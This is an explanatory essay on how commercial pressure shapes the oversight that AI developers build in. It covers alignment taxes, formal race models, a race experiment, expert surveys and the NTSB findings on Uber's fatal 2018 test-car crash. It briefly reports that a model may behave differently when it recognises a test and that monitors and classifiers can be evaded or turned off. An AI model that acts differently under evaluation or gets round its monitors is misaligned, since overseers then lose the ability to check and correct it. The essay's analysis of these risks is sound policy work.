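# How commercial pressure limits the oversight built into AI systems

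## What oversight costs a developer

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means any way in which people, or tools acting for them, check, correct or stop it. AI companies know of more forms of oversight than they use. Some add to the cost of every customer request, some make the product less useful, and others delay its release. Competition, release dates and running costs therefore influence which safeguards a company builds in and which it scales back or leaves out. Researchers disagree about how strong that influence is, partly because companies seldom publish their reasons. A safeguard may also be missing because it does not yet work well enough or because someone made a mistake.

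The AI systems discussed here learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by hand. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusts gradually until the model predicts text well. Learning to predict text does not teach a model to follow instructions, so developers have to add further training to teach it that. An engineer can read the line of a payroll program that computes overtime, but no line in a language model specifies which requests to refuse, and engineers cannot tell from its numbers how it will respond to a new request. Developers therefore find out how a model behaves largely by observing its outputs.

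Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described some limits of oversight to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before offering shares to the public. Dangerous capabilities may emerge unnoticed during training and come to light only after release, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that new models may also arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

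Different kinds of oversight burden a developer in different ways. Staff or outside experts can test a model before release, which takes days or weeks. After release, the developer can run a monitor, a second model or program that reads the first one's inputs, reasoning or actions and flags problems. The monitor uses computing power on every request it reads. A classifier, which sorts requests and answers into allowed and not allowed, also uses computing power on each request and will turn away some customers whose requests are harmless. Interpretability researchers try to understand how a model works, either by working out what its internal numbers represent or by building models simple enough to read. This work needs scarce specialists, and a simpler model may perform worse. The developer can also require a person to confirm an action before the system takes it, which makes the system less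 appealing if its selling point is that it works alone. The least selective option is to hold a model back until it has better safeguards.

None of these safeguards is enough by itself. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that people may get around its classifiers and monitors, that these may become outdated, and that someone may turn them off by accident. A developer therefore has reason to run, and pay for, several safeguards at once.

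### Three alignment taxes

People who work on AI safety use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost of a safer system over a less safe one. Alignment means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend. In the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, the contributors markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, it loses all performance, and the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. The contributors expect real cases to fall in between.

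The best-known breakdown of the tax comes from Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay he wrote out of his work on alignment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT:

- Performance tax: the aligned model does worse at some task than an unaligned baseline.
- Development tax: the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate its answers.
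- Time-to-deployment tax: the calendar time between a pretrained model, which has finished its general training on text, and a version aligned well enough to release.

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already drawn much the same distinction between performance, cost and date, to explain how unaligned systems might outcompete aligned ones.

Leike roughly estimates two of the taxes using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI retrained to follow instructions. He guesses that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that expense does not grow with the size of the model, so it is a smaller share of the cost of a larger one. The work first took about nine months, then about three once OpenAI could reuse its code and data. Leike doubts that this time saving will last, because models will at some point do tasks that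 people struggle to judge, and the old method will no longer work.

The performance tax is harder to value, because a company can't tell from a lower test score what the loss is worth. Leike measures the tax in computation. If the aligned model needs T% more computation when answering to match the baseline's score, the tax is T%. A developer can use extra computation, for example, to have the model write several answers to the same request and keep the best. Always taking the best of two answers doubles the computation, so the tax is 100%. For a developer who needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks, Leike multiplies four by 10% to get a tax of 40%.

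By his own definition, the second figure should be 30%. For 100 tasks, the baseline writes 100 answers. The aligned model writes one answer for each of 90 tasks and four for each of the other ten, or 130 in total. In general, if a share *f* of tasks needs *n* answers each, the tax is *f* × (*n* − 1), which is 100% in the first example and 30% in the second. The 40% would be right if the system first wrote a single answer, threw it away and then wrote four new ones. But counted that way, two new answers for every task would be a 200% tax, so no single rule yields both of his numbers. Elsewhere in the essay he counts only the extra amount, so a 1,000% tax on work worth 1% of a model's development budget brings that work to 11%. The error does little to weaken his argument, and both counts ignore the work of picking the best answer.

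The same unit can measure oversight more broadly. A monitor that uses a fifth as much computation as the model it reads adds 20% to the computation for each request. Similarly, researchers who want a model's reasoning to stay readable use the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computation or lost capability they would accept to keep it that way.

### Why companies avoid paying

Leike points out that even a company without rivals has reasons to avoid all three taxes. Customers pay less for a weaker model, high development costs discourage the company from investing in alignment at all, and each day of delay loses it revenue from customers who would gladly have used the unaligned version.

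Competition makes each of these worse. Suppose several companies have equally capable pretrained models, and one company aligns its model in a way that makes it worse at a particular skill. Customers who need that skill now have a reason to switch to a competitor whose model hasn't lost it. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market, especially for models sold through an API (the interface a customer's software uses to call the model), because API customers can switch easily. Other writers have turned this reasoning into formal models of a race between developers.

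Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safety restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users. Leike calls this only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

The argument is much weaker when a developer has no customers to lose. If a developer uses AI systems to do alignment research, Leike thinks a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable, depending on how much work the research requires. Delay would still matter, because the research has to keep pace with the models it is meant to make safe.

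### When safety work pays for itself

Sometimes the tax is negative because the aligned model is the better product, as happened with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI had people compare a model's outputs and then used their preferences as a reward signal in further training. The resulting models have the same architecture as GPT-3 and differ only in this training, yet the people judging them found their answers more appropriate and more faithful to explicit instructions. Leike notes that people on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to a GPT-3 model over 100 times larger, with 175 billion parameters and worked examples in its prompt.

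The training also made the first version of InstructGPT worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. The preference figures also did not account for content restrictions, which can annoy customers by blocking legitimate requests.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further, arguing that a negative tax is plausible for alignment work in general. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a commercial version of this claim when he told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has an obvious interest in saying so. InstructGPT also supports a narrower conclusion than either claim needs, because its training gave customers a benefit they could notice in every answer.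 Most customers would notice no benefit from a monitor that catches one dangerous action in a million, yet they still pay for it. Training a model to be helpful can therefore carry a negative tax even when monitoring the same model carries a positive one.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training method behind InstructGPT, describes two ways of dealing with the tax. The first is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them coordinate so that all pay together. The second is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. A law that requires every developer to test is an example of the first, and a cheaper monitor is an example of the second. Coordination addresses one part of Leike's argument, the existence of a rival who does not pay,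 and a cheaper safeguard addresses another, the size of that rival's advantage.

### The market in 2026

How much a given tax hurts a developer depends on how close its competitors are. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 161.29 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 161.00, with error ranges that overlap almost completely, so a change of leader may not mean a difference that customers would notice.

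Even a modest delay looks serious when a developer's lead is seven weeks. Leike's three months of alignment work would take longer than that, although companies can overlap the work on successive models. Anthropic accepted a delay of this sort in 2026, when it held back the pre-training of a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against model theft, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports.

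More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That figure overstates the revenue a delayed release would lose, since many of those customers had presumably switched from an older Claude model and would have kept paying for it. Still, revenue growth does seem to follow model quality. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use, though it says the season may also have contributed.

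It is less clear whether customers switch as easily as Leike supposed. In the first half of 2026, 83% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage rather than subscriptions, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut or cancel their spending at any time, and that five of them supply about a quarter of revenue. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different companies' models, models that anyone can download handled 13% of the text in April and more than half in August. Yet Anthropic kept nearly two-thirds of the spending there, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

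Other evidence suggests that customers stay. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, holds that Anthropic's coding tool is so embedded in customers' software pipelines and compliance rules that they will not switch to a better model elsewhere. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that for every $100 customers spent with Anthropic a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after accounting for those who left. But that figure reflects growth in AI spending as well as loyalty. A business that multiplies its total spending on AI can send a growing share of it to rivals and still spend more with Anthropic. Leike's assumption probably holds for software that only calls a model and can easily switch to another, but holds less well for firms that have rebuilt their work around one company's tools.

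His 10% can be compared with Anthropic's accounts. According to The Indian Express' figures, computing and infrastructure took 55% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. A safeguard that raised that whole bill by a tenth would cost 5.5% of revenue. Anthropic's operating margin in the June quarter was 8%, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The periods do not quite match, and the bill covers training as well as serving customers, so a monitor that only reads customers' requests would cost less. Even so, a 10% tax would be substantial. But Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus model by 20% in September, which suggests that it can absorb a cost of that size when it sees a reason to.

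The company makes Leike's argument in its own prospectus, warning that rivals who accept fewer restrictions may improve their models faster than it can, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose every risk they can think of, so the warning should be read with some caution.

### Telling commercial pressure from other causes

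Market figures can make it likely that developers skimp on oversight, but they cannot show that a particular developer did so in a particular case. That requires evidence of three things: people knew of a safer, feasible design at the time, the developer rejected it or scaled it back, and the reason was cost, speed or competition rather than technical immaturity or error.

The last condition is usually the hardest to meet. An investigator's finding, an internal document or a statement by the person who made the decision is much stronger evidence than a critic's inference from the order of events. Motives can also be mixed. If a company drops a monitor both because it is expensive and because it raises too many false alarms, commercial pressure is part of the cause.

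OpenAI's restrictions on DALL·E 2 show that safer image generators were feasible, and its competitors launched with fewer restrictions. But Leike offers no evidence of their reasons. They may have wanted OpenAI's customers, or they may have believed that people should be free to make the pictures they like. The number of users they won does not show which motive they had.

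## Models of a race between developers

Formal models of competition between AI developers start from assumptions about what each developer wants and how far safety work slows it down. The modeller then works out how much safety each developer would choose if it expected its rivals to reason the same way. The results can show when a developer gains by cutting safeguards and which remedies would remove that gain. Because the motives are assumed rather than inferred from evidence, such a model can't explain why OpenAI's competitors launched image generators with fewer restrictions.

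### A race with one winner

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

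Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster. For a company, enmity can measure how much less second place is worth than first, even without any dislike between rivals.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. How safe it can be depends on whether the second team would gain by choosing a lower level of safety than the leader.

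1. If the second team lets the leader win, the outcome is safe with probability *s*, and the second team values a safe outcome at 1 − *e*. Letting the leader win is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To win instead, the second team has to make up for its lower capability by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
3. It would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, and it values its own success at 1. Undercutting is therefore worth about *s* − Δ.
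4. Undercutting pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

If the leader's safety level rises above Δ/*e*, the second team will therefore cut corners and win. If the lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the cap is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. At that level the second team gets 0.2 whether it undercuts or not. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the second team would get 0.3 by letting it win and almost 0.4 by undercutting. Doubling the lead doubles the cap, and doubling the enmity halves it:

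| Highest safety level | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lead of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Lead of 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Armstrong and colleagues give the same cap without spelling out these steps, and their formula for the overall risk agrees with it. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, so a large μ means capability matters more than skimping on precautions. With *n* teams, the average lead is μ/(*n* + 1). The winner's average safety is this lead divided by *e*, and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), provided μ is no larger than *e*. Each extra team shrinks the average lead and so raises the probability of disaster.

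The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know nobody's, including their own. Its formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ and enmity are both 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

In every case the paper considers, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting safety would win the race. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 2, the risk is 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when everything is public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also reduce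 the risk slightly, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

AI companies' test scores are published, so their situation is closest to the public case, in which a team with a narrow lead takes few safety precautions. Keeping results secret would not necessarily be safer. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust, and trust reduces the risk in all three cases by lowering enmity.

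### Races that last longer

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once. *To Regulate or Not* (Han and colleagues, 2020) instead models a population of companies that race repeatedly and tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more. An unsafe company develops faster and saves the cost of precautions, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only for some combinations of risk and timing.

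Suppose two companies are in a short race, where the final prize outweighs everyday earnings. Unsafe companies work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but have a probability *p* of a setback that loses them the prize. If both companies make the same choice, each wins half the time, but unsafe companies finish races 1.5 times as often. Both therefore do better by being unsafe if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which is true when *p* is below one-third. Below that risk, a rule that made both companies safe would leave them worse off.

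Without a rule, companies learn caution only if the risk is much higher, because an unsafe company always beats a safe one to the finish. A company that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival averages a quarter of a prize if it is safe and 1.125 × (1 − *p*) prizes if it is unsafe, where *p* is the risk. Safe development therefore earns more only when the risk exceeds 78%. Regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%, because companies drift towards unsafe development although all of them would earn more if all were safe. This range would extend lower if the calculation included harm to anyone except the companies. Han and colleagues find that in longer races, under some conditions, policy should encourage companies to take more risk.

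Developers can also wait for a technology to become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that gain knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster hurts both states. The draft is about military technology but notes that technology companies face similar dynamics.

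The model's most awkward result for safety researchers is that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, both states can hold back while one is ahead, and they deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. An advance that cut the powerful version's risk from 21% to 16% would then raise the risk of each deployment from 5% to 16% when the states are level. Economists call this risk compensation.

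The effect ends once the states are deploying their most powerful versions anyway, and each further improvement in safety then reduces the risk. Rivals with high enmity reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to help when competition is already fierce. A commercial equivalent of the effect would be a cheap monitor that leads a company to release an agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps) it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. The monitor might catch most of the agent's dangerous actions and still leave the public worse off than if the company had waited.

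Stafford and colleagues' *Safety Not Guaranteed* also differs from the earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice*, on the effect of large leads. In the earlier model a larger lead always allows more safety, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a state that has fallen behind may gamble on the technology it already has. It does so if enmity is high and that weaker technology has a decent chance of working. The risk falls if the state catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance more safely. If it is too far behind for the gamble to work, it waits. The models differ because the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* wins for certain once it has set its safety low enough, whereas in *Safety Not Guaranteed* either side can win in any period.

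Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, asks whether a sufficiently terrible disaster would stop the race. The prize is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first developer to deploy it pays an investment *I* and, with probability π, obtains an asset worth *V*. Otherwise both developers suffer a loss *D*. If the follower receives a share *S* of a successful asset, the payoffs are:

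- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a developer leads or follows. Leading is therefore better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large the disaster. But leading has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because a developer there would deploy at an expected loss to avoid coming second.

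Suppose the investment is 10, the probability of success is 80%, each side loses 100 in a disaster, and the follower gets nothing if the leader succeeds. Leading is better than following once the asset is worth more than 12.5, but it is profitable on average only above 37.5. Between these values, a developer would rather lead than follow even though it expects a loss. If each side instead loses 200 in a disaster, the lower threshold stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 62.5, so this range widens. Tan also considers developers who each believe they are more careful than their rival. Each then has an extra reason to go first, because it fears the rival's mistakes, and this reason gets stronger as the potential disaster gets larger.

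The cancellation holds only if someone is about to deploy. With the original figures and an asset worth 20, the leader can expect to lose 14 and the follower 20 if someone deploys, but neither loses anything if both wait. A developer that trusts its rival to wait should therefore wait too, and one that expects its rival to deploy should try to deploy first. Tan acknowledges the contrast with a RAND Corporation model, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. They model the decision before the race begins, while Tan assumes by default that a rival will accelerate. The prospect of a larger disaster therefore deters developers only if they can still credibly promise each other to wait.

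Sharing the prize works even without such a promise. In the same example, if the follower receives 40% of the value, the two thresholds meet at 62.5 and the suicide region disappears. Tan proposes private liability as a second remedy and calculates that it would have to reach twice each side's loss.

### Evidence from players and experts

All these models assume that developers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in the developers' position. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, each of whom played as one of two companies in a race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points than a safe one, whatever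 the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Only players who won or tied could lose all their earnings from the race because of unsafe choices. The probability of this loss was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players chose unsafe development in 64%, 56% and 56% of rounds respectively.

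The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People facing a 90% maximum were no more cautious than people facing 60%, and a player's willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe choices. The higher figure for the 10% group, which the researchers added later, is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that adjust for differences such as nationality. In that group, 69% of people came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

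The prize may explain why the extra risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each, but a player who made a single unsafe choice would win outright. Even with the maximum risk set at 90%, that player would have only a 10% risk of losing everything and would expect to earn about 99 points. Being unsafe in every round was a bad strategy, but being slightly less safe than the opponent was a very good one, much as it is in *Racing to the Precipice*.

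The paper's main findings come from analyses that the researchers devised after seeing these results. Players tended to match each other's choices. Among those who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development. In the form of analysis registered in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the ratio is only about 1.3 and is not quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent matching may therefore reflect pairs that were more or less cautious throughout.

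The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance when the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. The payment rules also offer a simpler explanation than fear of falling behind, because a player who expected to lose faced no risk from unsafe development and could only gain money by choosing it.

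Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. But every participant had a rival and the same incentive to beat them, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have acted without competition. It most clearly suggests that increasing the winner's loss from an accident may change little if a small cut in safety still wins a large prize. If companies also match their rivals' choices, a safety policy that depends on rivals' behaviour would quickly break down.

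In a study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave "competitive dynamics" an expected severity of 3.49 out of 5 over five years, level with the most severe of the 24 risks assessed. The term means that developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. It involved 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, and each rated the severity only of risks in their own field.

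The experts who rated the risk from competition estimated, on average, a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk. The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since $100 billion in financial losses would count. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five chosen most often.

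### Second place, customers and liability

AI companies differ from the racers in these models in ways that mostly favour safety. Second place is worth a lot, since several companies earn large revenues at once even though they often swap the lead in capability. If second place is worth 70% as much as first, enmity in the first model is 0.3, and a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.67, compared with only 0.2 at full enmity. But the companies' race has no finishing line, so they come under pressure again at every release.

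Precautions also don't always slow a developer down. In a discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model on the LessWrong forum, a commenter pointed out that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. For example, customers preferred InstructGPT because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions.

The model can include customers who value safety. If their preference offsets a fraction *v* of the ground a developer loses by taking precautions, the cap on the leader's safety becomes Δ/((1 − *v*)*e*). Offsetting half the loss raises the cap in the earlier example from 0.4 to 0.8. If customers offset all of it, precautions no longer set a developer back in the race, and the cap disappears.

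Liability can have the same effect. Suppose a court makes the team that causes a disaster pay a penalty worth half the value of winning. Undercutting becomes less attractive to the second team because it raises that team's chance of having to pay. The same calculation with the penalty included also gives a cap of 0.8. If every team had to pay this penalty after a disaster, the cap would rise only to 0.6, because the second team would also have to pay if the leader caused the disaster.

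*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines when incentives to make products safe work in practice. Companies in many industries make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue and regulators impose penalties. Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it and would themselves suffer without it. A business will notice if an AI system keeps deleting its files, and will switch to another supplier. It has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same system to attack a hospital, and it would struggle to tell whether that safeguard worked.

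The courts could make the developer pay for the attack on the hospital, but only if the victims can trace the harm to the developer and prove it responsible, and the developer has enough money to pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and reduces the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It saves society an expected $500 million, so it is clearly worth buying. But a company with only $10 billion to lose saves an expected $50 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it will leave the safeguard out even if the courts work perfectly. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between what the company saves and what society saves, if insurers could estimate the risk and afford the claim.

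Askell and colleagues propose cooperation between developers where markets and the law fall short. They expect it to be more likely when developers trust each other, gain more from joint caution, lose little by being cautious alone, gain little by exploiting a cautious rival, and would all suffer from a race. The last condition conflicts with Tan's result only if developers have already stopped expecting each other to cooperate. The risk of a shared disaster gives them a reason to agree to wait, but each must also be able to check that the other is waiting.

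## Uber's test cars and the safety driver, 2018

The formal models are based on the assumption that developers trade safety for speed. An accident investigator can check whether a particular developer did so by reading the system's logs and asking the company to explain its design. The best independent record of this kind is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. It covers a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, in which a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian.

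The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 mph. The speed limit was 45 mph. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

### The perception system

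The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software combined their readings, classified each object and predicted where it would go. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop, but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
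| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

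Two design choices made this confusion worse. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road. The software also had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from the movements of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian.

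It would have been safer for the software to keep the earlier positions and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber made both changes after the accident. In its own simulation, the newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

The Board recorded no explanation from Uber for the earlier design. The Board expected a system still in development to misclassify things, but people crossing mid-road were a known hazard. Uber had used motorised dummies to train its operators for it, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The Board concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

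### The one-second delay

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed not to brake for the next second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real. The operator could also take over in that time, but no alert prompted her to.

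After the delay, the car braked if it could still prevent a collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make an impact less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Uber told the Board that it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This is partly a safety concern, since the driver behind may run into the braking car. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, although the Board does not say whether false alarms caused any of them. The Board accepted that a short delay could be technically reasonable, but it objected to the rule against hard braking once a crash was unavoidable and found that this rule had increased the risk.

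The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of these rules' effect. The car covered about 22 metres in its last 1.2 seconds. If it had started braking at the beginning of that period but kept to Uber's limits, it would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, because the braking would have taken more than a second to reach the permitted maximum. After the accident Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Removing the delay would therefore have helped much more if Uber had also let the car brake more abruptly.

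Uber later phased out the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time, and at that speed a car needs less room to stop and can take longer to confirm that a hazard is real.

### Volvo's own brakes

The Volvo came with an automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. Fortune (2018), citing the Board's preliminary findings, reported that this was meant to reduce "erratic behavior". In the final report, Volvo and Uber give more specific reasons: the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

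Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo specified the system to work for pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed when the brakes would have engaged. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles, restaged the accident with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially. The Board found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

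By December 2018 Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo when each system should take priority. The obstacle was therefore engineering work that took nine months at most, an example of what Leike calls a development tax. The Board's account does not show that Uber had weighed this work against its schedule, so a commercial motive for leaving it undone is only an inference.

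### The operator

The software relied on an attentive person to handle whatever it could not. The Board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. While the car was moving, the operator had spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone.

The Board regards this as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to watch a system less closely when it seldom fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Complacency can make supervision worse as automation improves, much as people come to approve most of what a coding agent asks them to check.

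Uber banned phone use and had installed cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone reported an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors who did watch them caught 18 operators using phones, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the crash. Uber could have checked recordings regularly, or used cameras that detect when an operator looks away and sound a warning, as it did after the accident. The Board recorded no reason for the lack of checks, but found that Uber's poor oversight had contributed to the crash.

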